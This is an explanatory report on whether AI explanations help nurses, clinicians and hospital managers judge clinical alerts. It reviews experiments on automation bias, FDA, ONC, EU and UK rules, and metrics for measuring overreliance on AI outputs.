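Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested whether such reasons improve nurses' assessments. They published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and describe it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who took part each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they reported high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

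For every case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition, and with both the prediction and the annotations. The table shows how their performance changed compared with having no AI.

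| What participants saw | When the AI was most correct | When the AI was most misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with or without annotations | 53% to 67% better | 96% to 120% worse |
| Annotations only | Better, but by less | Worse, but by less |

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, participants rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases. Correct predictions would widen that gap to about 5 points. The most misleading predictions would nearly close it or reverse it, with participants slightly more worried about the patients who were safe.

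The annotations did not significantly change the results when participants also saw the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants followed the AI's wrong predictions, and their performance collapsed, even when the explanatory data did not support those predictions. Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

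If he is right, a hospital might do better to show the reasons before the percentage, or to leave the percentage out. But the experiment didn't vary the order, and annotations alone also misled participants when the AI was wrong. Highlighting some data probably draws attention away from the rest, which is harmful if the software highlights the wrong data.

Misleading predictions also led participants to misjudge some cases that were easy for people working without the AI. They consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Morey, Rayo and Woods say the participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and conclude that the AI changed how they thought rather than making them lazy. That conclusion is less certain than the results, since people who don't look closely will also fail to recognise mistakes.

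The figures for the most correct and most misleading predictions are extremes, so they don't show whether the AI would help on average. If every prediction were one or the other, with a gain of 60% or a loss of 108% (the midpoint of each range), about 64% would have to be the most correct kind for the gains to offset the losses. Most real predictions fall somewhere in between, and the researchers deliberately included some cases that were hard for the algorithm.

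This is by far the largest test of AI explanations on people in nursing, but only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed. Most of the students were undergraduates, and the students took part through a course activity. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but 12 people are too few to show how working nurses would do. Unlike the nurse who went to the man with fast breathing, the participants couldn't go to the bedside, so the experiment tests the earlier decision of which patients to worry about. A misleadingly low prediction is especially dangerous at that stage because it may mean nobody visits the patient.

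### Two explanations of the same alert

Rahman and colleagues also asked the 14 critical-care clinicians they interviewed what they would do if two explanation methods disagreed. They showed the clinicians two patients whose deterioration the software had correctly predicted, along with the three main factors from each method. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's existing alarm, while the other method didn't list it. For the second patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

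The disagreement didn't bother most participants, provided the alert was right. Three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would probably always take an alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job. Twelve participants saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient and as something to weigh against everything else they knew.

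This attitude makes sense if every alert leads to a bedside visit, because the explanation then doesn't affect whether the nurse goes. It may still affect what she checks first and what she tells the physician. If the alert is false, the explanation could determine whether she discovers the mistake.

Participants also judged explanations by whether they matched their own thinking. Twelve said that such a match fostered trust, and four said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge their view. One senior doctor found one method more convincing because it fitted what the doctor already believed, but by that standard a familiar explanation for a wrong alert would also be convincing.

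The nurses wanted explanations most for complex patients and difficult decisions, and much less for routine decisions such as ordering blood tests or giving pain relief. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a vital sign instead of a single value. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff need explanations more, while senior staff use AI mainly to confirm their own view and look at its reasons when it surprises them. The researchers also expect explanations to matter less as people gain experience with a tool. The evidence is limited because only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a factor in how much explanation people need, and only three had worked for less than ten years. None had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so the researchers couldn't observe anyone's needs changing. Morey,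 Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from it or recover from its mistakes. Both claims can be true, since a junior nurse may want an explanation more without being better or worse at judging it.

### What nurses say about AI and what they do with it

Most research on nurses and explanations records nurses' opinions. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine hospitals in Shanghai. All had spent at least three months using the same AI system, which recommends how urgently a patient needs care. The nurses rated statements about the system from 1 to 7, including whether it gave understandable reasons.

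Nurses who found the system more explainable had a better attitude towards using it. A nurse whose explainability rating was one standard deviation higher tended to have an attitude score about 0.4 standard deviations higher, allowing for the other factors in the model (standardised coefficient 0.385, 95% interval 0.280 to 0.484). Nurses with a better attitude also tended to have a stronger intention to keep using the system (0.629). Because each nurse answered all the questions at one time, those who liked the system may have rated everything about it more highly.

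The survey didn't record whether the AI's recommendations were right or which ones the nurses overrode, so even a reliable link between explainability and intention wouldn't show that the explanations helped nurses judge patients.

In the survey, nurses who felt able to question or override the system without blame had a better attitude to it (0.401). This feeling could also matter when a nurse spots a bad explanation. It was almost unrelated to how explainable nurses found the system, so clearer reasons may do little for a nurse who is afraid to disagree with it.

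Other recent work has the same gap. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 13 of 14 nurses described AI as supporting their decisions, but the study cautions that this doesn't show their decisions were better. *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, a review, reports that explainable AI improves trust and adoption and could help teach novices. Studies of mixed groups may include hardly any nurses. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 professionals about explanations of heart failure warnings, but only two were nurses. One of them wanted the chart to include normal ranges, a useful suggestion but not evidence of what nurses in general need.

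None of these studies measured whether explanations led nurses to escalate more real alerts and fewer false ones, or whether physicians responded better to calls that included the AI's reasons. Results from physicians reading scans can't answer either question, because those physicians have different knowledge than nurses and don't have to persuade someone else before treatment can start.

### Explanations written for nurses

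Nurses can judge an explanation only if they understand it, and the people who build AI systems may not be good at writing for them. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) studied 194 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had already worked or done research in data science. The students had to explain an imaginary device that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs, for use by nurses or trained volunteers in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

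The students had attended lectures and a lab session on explaining AI, and the assignment was designed to take about eight hours. Each wrote a general account of the device, such as a handbook, and an explanation of one patient's result. In the first experiment, 124 students chose whom to write for and received one of several versions of a policy on clear explanations. In the second, the other 70 had to write the handbook for nurses or volunteers and the individual explanation for patients, and their grades depended on following the policy.

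The researchers judged that 84% of the handbooks in the second experiment required knowledge of machine learning. Many explanations in the study used terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix" where a clinician would expect sensitivity and specificity. One student explained a result with a printed list of SHAP scores for the top row of pixels in the photograph. Some handbooks reported the device's accuracy for different groups of patients but didn't specify for nurses which groups needed extra care.

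Changing the wording of the policy made little difference. Grading students on the policy made them follow more of its requirements and consider how people would use the device, but didn't make the explanations easier to understand. The few good handbooks presented the device's mistakes as false positives and false negatives, and described its limitations and biases so that staff would know when to challenge a result. A nurse could use that information without learning how the software works.

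No nurses read the handbooks in the experiment, so the 84% is an expert estimate of how many handbooks would confuse nurses. The researchers had interviewed medical professionals and patients beforehand, but acknowledge that they may have judged the explanations more harshly than ordinary users would. The students also had no access to clinicians, whereas a company could ask nurses to help write and test its handbook.

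## What do hospital managers need explained, and what do regulators require?

The few good handbooks in that experiment described the device's mistakes and the limits of its use. A hospital manager needs similar information to decide whether to buy a system, which wards should use it and when to switch it off. She can spend weeks on each of these decisions, and she doesn't have to judge single alerts.

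The reasons shown beside individual alerts are of little use to a hospital manager, but a count of them could be useful. If length of stay were the top factor in 60 of 100 alerts, she would want to know, because that reason gives nurses nothing to check. Such a count is a simple kind of global explanation. It shows what drives the alarm, but not how often the alarm is right.

### Buying the ward alarm

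Suppose the company selling the invented ward alarm offers a trial month in which the software records its alerts but doesn't sound, so staff treat patients as they would without it. The software records 100 alerts, 30 of them for patients who got worse. The manager then asks a senior nurse to review the month's emergency calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care. The nurse finds 50 patients who got worse, including 20 for whom the software recorded no alert. For 18 of the other 30, staff had phoned a physician before the alarm would have sounded.

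Staff would therefore have learned something new about 12 patients from the alarm. If a full check takes six minutes, 100 alerts take ten hours of nursing time, or 50 minutes for each new warning. If staff had already known about 27 of the 30, only three warnings would have been new, and each would have taken three hours and 20 minutes. The company could advertise the same figures in both cases, with 30% of alerts real and 60% of deteriorating patients caught, but the manager might reasonably buy the alarm only in the first.

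Five facts could change her decision:

| Fact | Finding that would count against the alarm | Can she check it without statistical staff? |
|---|---|---|
| How many alerts are real on her wards | 5 in 100 instead of 30 | Yes, by counting |
| How many deteriorating patients get no alert | 40 of 50 instead of 20 | Yes, from records of emergency calls and transfers |
| How many real alerts come before staff know | 3 of 30 instead of 12 | Yes, by comparing times in the records |
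| For which patients the alarm works badly | A group that her hospital often treats | Partly, because local numbers are soon too small |
| Who retests the alarm, and who can switch it off | Nobody, or only the seller | Yes, by reading the contract |

Counts from one month give only rough estimates. If 30 of 100 alerts are real, the true share could be from about 22% to 40%, and an alarm that catches 30 of 50 deteriorating patients might catch between 46% and 72% in the long run. That is precise enough to reject an alarm that is almost always false, but not to choose between two products that catch 60% and 65% of patients. The manager also can't tell from these counts whether patients do better with the alarm. For that, she needs a comparison with similar patients whose nurses don't have it, and someone who can analyse the results.

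#### Where to use it and when to stop

In the earlier split of the 100 alerts, 28 of the 80 alerts for medical patients were real, as were two of the 20 for surgical patients. Nurses would spend about 17 minutes checking alerts for each real one on a medical ward, and an hour on a surgical ward. Even so, the 10% chance that a surgical alert is real is above the 5% that justified a visit in the earlier example, and 20 alerts are too few to establish the true rate. The manager should count for longer before deciding whether to switch the alarm off for surgical patients.

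False alerts are harder to count once staff respond to them, because a patient treated early may never deteriorate, and the alert then looks false. The nurse could instead record whether she found a problem when she reached the bedside. If she finds one after about 30 alerts in 100 during the first few months, the manager and the wards can agree to investigate any month with fewer than 20 in 100, a rule they can apply without understanding the model. If nothing had changed, the count would fall that low by chance in only about one month in 100, so a low count probably means that something has changed, such as the patients or the way staff record vital signs.

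### Institutional explanations

The last two facts in the table depend on the people who built and maintain the alarm. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, use the term "institutional explanation" for an account of what a system's makers wanted it to do, how clinicians shaped its design, how it performed in real use, what remains uncertain and when it will next be audited. They argue that an accuracy score or a reason for one output means little to medical professionals without this background. They compare this to Helen Nissenbaum's point that a patient accepts a consent form because she already trusts the training, licensing and oversight of surgeons, and that the form couldn't create that trust by itself.

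Software with a high accuracy score can still work poorly in a clinic. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate, roughly as good as people, on well-lit, perfectly centred photographs. In practice, many photographs were blurry, dark or off centre. The software did far worse with these or couldn't read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. A manager could have discovered the risk by asking what the test photographs looked like and comparing them with her own clinic's.

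The date of a test matters as well as its result. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a tool from Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, to predict which patients would deteriorate rapidly. Nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think the hospitals could defend this choice at first, because the alternatives were hearsay and studies not yet peer-reviewed. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and better research was available. They argue that by then it was no longer adequate to rely on the tool without an independent test.

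Sometimes the known failure is in the equipment that supplies the data. Theunissen and Browning describe how pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, often give readings that are too high for people with darker skin. If the ward alarm used these readings, it could underestimate the danger to these patients. The screen might then list "normal oxygen" as a reason for a low score, which would accurately describe how the model reached the score but falsely reassure staff. A nurse who repeated the measurement with the same device would get the same error. The manager can ask the company whether it tested for this and buy more accurate equipment if necessary.

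Ward staff also need this information. Theunissen and Browning describe how a friend of one of them had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when staff pressed her to have another round. Software had predicted that the extra round would make her cancer less likely to return. The staff couldn't tell her how the makers had trained the software, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. This is one anecdote, but a hospital could easily prevent the problem by giving staff a page with the answers.

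Theunissen and Browning rely on argument and examples, so their paper doesn't show that institutional explanations lead anyone to choose better systems. Managers can also trust an institutional explanation more than they should, especially since the seller usually writes it. Suppose 90% of companies with a good alarm promise yearly audits, and so do 80% of those with a bad one. The promise then has a strength of only about 1.1 (90/80). If 60% of companies with a good alarm and 15% of those with a bad one would allow a silent trial month at the buyer's hospital, agreeing to the trial has a strength of 4 (60/15). A manager without technical knowledge can therefore learn more from what a seller lets her test than from the seller's description of how carefully it worked.

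### Can a professional review the reasons?

Regulators could support these judgements by requiring evidence that named users, in the time they have, accept correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. None of the rules described here requires this, though some come closer than others.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the US Food and Drug Administration interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

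1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion is the closest to the working definition of a meaningful explanation. FDA recommends that makers meet it by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, which data the developers used, and how the software performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show anything that might weaken the recommendation, such as missing or unexpected data. FDA wants the most relevant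 information to come first, with more detail available when needed, so that users aren't overloaded.

Much of this would help a manager more than a nurse. A manager can compare the patients in the validation studies with those at her own hospital, while a physician at a bedside won't read about the studies. The information about missing data is more useful on the ward, where a nurse can use it to decide which measurement to repeat.

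#### Too urgent to review

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, add that urgency increases automation bias because users can't consider other information properly. They also say automation bias can result in users failing to act because no prompt appeared. On the invented ward, a nurse might overlook a deteriorating patient because the alarm hasn't sounded.

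The agency's examples show how the time available can change the treatment of similar software:

| Time for review | Too urgent |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

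Software in the left-hand column gives a single recommendation, which would normally fail the third criterion. But under the 2026 guidance, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA still oversees software in the right-hand column.

The previous guidance, from 2022, also excluded time-critical software, but under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that moving the limit to the fourth criterion doesn't change FDA's overall approach. It also notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The ward alarm is an easy case, because Faruq and Deoras's list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis,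 and alerts a professional. A tool that predicts deterioration over the next three days would be harder to classify.

FDA's approach accounts for clinicians' limited time better than a demand for clear explanations would. But the fourth criterion is only used to decide whether software is regulated as a device. The guidance doesn't specify which other requirements apply to software that is regulated, so it doesn't establish what the ward alarm's screen should show the nurse.

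FDA also does not require proof that professionals can use the reasons given for a recommendation to catch mistakes. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could show that physicians find and understand the reasons even if every recommendation in it were correct. The guidance is not binding, and developers can use other methods if these allow independent review.

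The FDA's preference for lists of options over a single directive has a similar weakness. A list leaves the choice to the physician, but she may not review the options independently, as Spitzer and colleagues' experiment showed with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses.

### Disclosure in electronic health records

A second set of US rules covers software in electronic health records. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, certifies record systems, and providers need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Its HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to make "source attributes" available for decision-support tools by the end of 2024.

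HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the information required about a tool, including who developed and funded it, what it is for, which uses are out of scope and what data the developers used to train and test it. Users had to be able to see a plain-language description on the screen, open it from there or follow a link to it. A letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares this "model card" to a nutrition label.

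ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all source attribute requirements from 28 December 2026. It also removes the requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The wider purpose is to reduce the burden on developers, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*.

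When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. For the final rule, it relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). This is believable, since a nurse with one minute has no reason to open a page about training data. But the developers who reported it also had to supply the information.

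Model cards may also help the people who choose and supervise the software, even if clinicians rarely use them. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), so at least one group representing hospitals thought it was worth having. A manager needs to read a model card only before buying the software and again when it changes, so counting how often clinicians open the cards would miss most of their value to managers.

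ONC's reasoning also raises a problem for FDA's fourth criterion. FDA treats information about a tool's purpose, data and testing as part of what lets a professional independently review a recommendation. If most clinicians ignore this information in the health record, supplying it doesn't mean anyone will do the review. The agencies regulate different things, so their rules don't conflict legally, but together they suggest that much of this information should go to someone other than the bedside clinician.

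Developers may continue to provide model cards voluntarily, and contracts, FDA rules or anti-discrimination laws may still require some of them to provide similar information. Otherwise, hospitals will have to negotiate for it. Legal 500 advises providers to review their licence and service agreements, because many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on a model card, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the seller's terms. Hospitals would still need the trial month even with a complete card, because the card can't show how many alerts are real on their own wards.

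### The European Union's two kinds of explanation

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties towards the people who use AI and gives a separate right to the people affected by it. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. These instructions would give a manager part of the fourth fact in the table.

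Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide to ignore it. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system works. The authority requirement is useful because a nurse may recognise a false alert and still be afraid to override it.

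These articles describe the right abilities, but they don't specify how a provider should prove that users have them or how much time users must have. A hospital could train its nurses and let them override the alarm, but still give each nurse 20 alerts in half an hour, which is too little time to find the false ones.

The duties also do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Older accounts that give an earlier timetable are out of date. For example, *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the obligations as phasing in through 2027.

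#### Does the right to an explanation cover medical devices?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Ankolekar presents this as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven medical recommendations. But the article, as enacted in 2024, covers only systems listed in Annex III. Most AI in medical devices is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so the right doesn't apply unless the system is also listed in that annex.

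Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding whether people are eligible for public health care. A patient whom triage software placed low in the queue might therefore be able to demand an explanation from the hospital, but a patient on the invented ward probably could not, even though the alarm's mistake could harm him just as badly.

#### "Meaningful information" in data protection law

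The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have serious effects. Most clinical AI is not covered because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight that should protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. If the clinician simply accepts the AI's output, the patient gets neither real oversight nor an explanation.

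In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could.

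That last form of explanation is a counterfactual. It would help the customer find a wrong entry in her file, but it wouldn't show whether the credit check is usually right about people with the same data. The ruling therefore gives "meaningful" a practical sense that fits contesting a decision better than judging a prediction.

Ankolekar suggests a stricter standard for explanations given to patients. An explanation would cover the system's recommendation, its confidence level, its main limitations and the alternatives. Researchers would then question patients on these points to check whether they can use the explanation, rather than only checking whether one was provided. Testing comprehension would also improve the rules for staff, though a nurse could pass such a test and still be unable to spot a false alert.

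### The United Kingdom's AI Airlock workshop

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has asked the people involved about explanations. In its AI Airlock programme, regulators and companies work together on the problems of real AI products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a virtual workshop on 18 March 2025 with participants from the National Health Service, government, industry and universities.

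Their test case was OncoFlow, software that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts information from the patient's records, and a second matches it to treatments using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. In small groups, participants discussed three ways to explain such a system:

- An explainability statement describes in ordinary language how the system reaches its decisions.
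- Model reasoning shows the steps from the patient's data to the recommendation, like a flowchart.
- Quantitative methods produce feature attributions, such as SHAP scores.

Participants agreed that different readers need different explanations, and many wanted a short summary with details on request. They thought too much information could reduce confidence and too little could lead to blind trust. One argument was that designers should assume minimal expertise because limited knowledge of AI can make users overconfident. The QCancer study, in which most people misread the SHAP scores, also supports this assumption.

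For OncoFlow, participants especially wanted the reasoning to show what information the system lacked. A record may not include a patient's home circumstances or preferences, which doctors normally learn by talking to the patient. A physician can quickly use a list of such gaps to decide what to ask, without having to follow the software's reasoning. Listing these gaps is also similar to what FDA recommends about missing data.

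Some of the other suggestions are less convincing. Participants expected teams to read the model's reasoning faster as they became familiar with it. Teams may read faster because they learn where to look or because they stop reading carefully, and the time saved wouldn't show which. Participants also saw value in checking whether several explanation methods agree with each other and with what clinicians find plausible, but neither kind of agreement shows that the output is right.

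Participants in the workshop, which the MHRA calls a simulation, discussed explanations but did not use them to judge whether recommendations were right or wrong. The report therefore contains informed opinions but no measurements of performance. It raises the problem of how people can detect errors in an AI's logic in practice, but does not resolve it. The findings address differences between users more closely than anything else considered here, but they are also the least binding, and the MHRA states that they are not its formal policy.

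The workshop distinguished the needs of developers, regulators, clinicians and patients, but not those of hospital managers. The ratings from Kyrimi and colleagues' panel didn't include any managers' views either. Yet managers might gain the most from the workshop's proposed standard template for explainability statements. If every statement used the same headings, managers could compare alarms more easily. The template would need to include results as well as descriptions, such as how many alerts were real at each hospital that tested the alarm, how many deteriorating patients it missed and when someone last checked these figures.

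## Which measurements show that an explanation helped?

Such a template could also report whether the alarm's explanations help the people who read them, provided that the company measured whether nurses became better at telling real alerts from false ones. The manager could not infer this from accurate reports that 90% of nurses liked the explanations, or that nurses followed more alerts when they saw an explanation.

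Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 studies in which people evaluated the explanations of a working AI system. They write that most papers on evaluating explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. A study can measure all three without reporting how often users accepted wrong outputs or how long they took.

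Many papers don't test their explanations with users. Of the 274 healthcare papers that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues examined in the last stage of their search, 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 didn't evaluate the explanation. The reviewers also left out studies in which people simulated the AI or wrote its explanations, because real systems have limits that a simulation may not reproduce. This rule is sensible for a guide to designing explanations, but it excludes experiments such as the ECG study in Siena, in which a cardiologist wrote the explanations.

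### Ratings of satisfaction, preference and trust

Researchers measure satisfaction by asking users how much they agree with statements about an explanation and averaging the answers. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, covers qualities such as understandability, completeness and usefulness. Preference is simpler to measure, as the share of users or cases for which one explanation is the favourite.

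*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* used both measures with ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. Each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and a prediction of whether each patient needed hospital care or could stay at home. For every patient, they saw three explanations: SHAP scores, a small decision tree that can be read as if-then rules, and a Bayesian network. They rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether they understood it intuitively and whether it helped them "take a proper decision".

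SHAP scored highest on both questions. Infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their cases, while emergency doctors preferred it in 44% of theirs and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors already have in their heads.

The researchers chose the patients so that 50 of the clinicians' 100 judgements concerned a wrong prediction. The clinicians still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

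This result doesn't show that the explanations caused the clinicians to agree, because nobody judged the predictions without them. It also doesn't show whether SHAP misled people more than the decision tree, since the clinicians gave one verdict after seeing all three explanations. Every clinician saw the five right predictions first, which could have built trust and raised agreement. The two who talked through their reasoning seemed to find the wrong cases harder, which may also have raised agreement. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the only reasonable choice.

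Ratings also vary a lot between people. Each patient in the Pavia study had two reviewers, and no pair reached moderate agreement on any method (a weighted kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A hospital could therefore choose an explanation for its high average score and find that some of its clinicians dislike it.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found a similar gap between ratings and judgement in a survey of 33 physicians. The physicians preferred a box drawn around the finding together with a written report, and rated this combination best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But across all the explanation methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

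People's ratings of an explanation sometimes reflect its format. In Rago and colleagues' study of cancer-risk scores, participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. When the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 written as text over SHAP drawn as a chart, so participants may simply have preferred reading text.

Preferences are still worth knowing, because an explanation can't help if nobody reads it. They can also show that different readers need different versions. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of a diagnosis. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This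 is a reason to consider counterfactuals when writing for patients, though it doesn't show that patients would use them to question a wrong diagnosis.

Trust ratings work the same way, with statements about whether the system is reliable or predictable. A higher score isn't necessarily better. On the invented ward, where 70 of 100 alerts are false, nurses might make better decisions if the explanations lowered their trust in the alarm. Trust ratings also can't replace observing what people do, because someone may report the same trust in two versions of a system and follow one far more often.

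### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well a user can predict what the model will do. The gain from an explanation is:

gain in simulatability = share of outputs predicted correctly with explanations − share predicted correctly without them

The test works best on new patients, after the user has studied explanations for other patients. An on-screen explanation for the same patient may give away the answer, as "the fever and low platelets suggest sepsis" would.

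Asking people to predict a model's outputs measures their understanding more directly than asking whether they understand it. Suppose explanations teach a nurse that the ward alarm sounds when lactate is high and breathing is fast, and she can now predict 95 of 100 outputs instead of 70. She will correctly predict an alert for a patient who is recovering from a seizure, but she won't necessarily know that the alert is false.

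Users benefit from predicting the model only if they also know something about the disease, as with the pneumonia model's low scores for asthma patients. Measuring prediction also misses some useful explanations. A nurse who can confirm a breathing rate of 28 may judge that alert better, even if she can't predict what the alarm will do for the next patient.

### Weight of advice

Weight of advice measures how far people move towards a recommendation. They first give their own estimate, then see the AI's advice and give a final estimate:

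weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. A weight of 0 means the person didn't change their answer, and a weight of 1 usually means they adopted the advice completely.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used this measure with 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each read a patient's past diagnoses and estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. The AI then predicted a heart attack, and the participant could revise the estimate. Everyone did this twice with similar patients, once with only the prediction and once with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation marked the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and absent diagnoses that would have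 changed it if present.

The median weight of advice was 0 with the prediction alone and 0.31 with the explanation (p = 0.002). At least half the participants therefore ignored the unexplained prediction. With a weight of 0.31, a nurse who first estimated the risk at 40% and then saw a prediction of 100% would have raised the estimate to about 59%.

The explanation clearly convinced people, and it moved their estimates in the right direction because the study included only patients whose heart attack the AI had correctly predicted. The result therefore can't show whether the explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong, which is called discrimination. If the explanation had been just as convincing when the AI wrongly predicted a heart attack, it would have made those estimates worse. Researchers can measure discrimination by including wrong advice and subtracting the average weight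 people give it from the average weight they give right advice.

The participants' ratings would have led to a different conclusion. Panigutti and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in trust (p = 0.88), intention to use the system or change in confidence. Most participants wanted an explanation but were dissatisfied with the one they got. One doctor wrote that it turned the decision into a "lengthy and arduous process". The study was too small to rule out modest effects on the ratings, but it shows that an explanation can change people's judgement even if they don't like it.

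The formula gives no value for someone whose first estimate equals the advice, so the researchers had to leave out two people who had started at 100%. It also doesn't distinguish between moving toward the advice and moving away from it, so a nurse who moved from 40% down to about 21% would have the same weight of 0.31 as one who moved up to 59%.

Complete acceptance isn't always ideal either. The researchers treated the AI's yes-or-no prediction as advice of 100% probability, but a sensible nurse wouldn't be certain of a heart attack just because an imperfect system predicted one. One of the doctors asked for a numerical probability from the AI, since participants had to give one themselves.

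### Accepting right and wrong outputs

To tell whether an explanation improves judgement, researchers need to count separately how often users accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. These counts give the rates of underreliance and overreliance.

In a hypothetical test, an AI answers yes or no for 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, users accept 85% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

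| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
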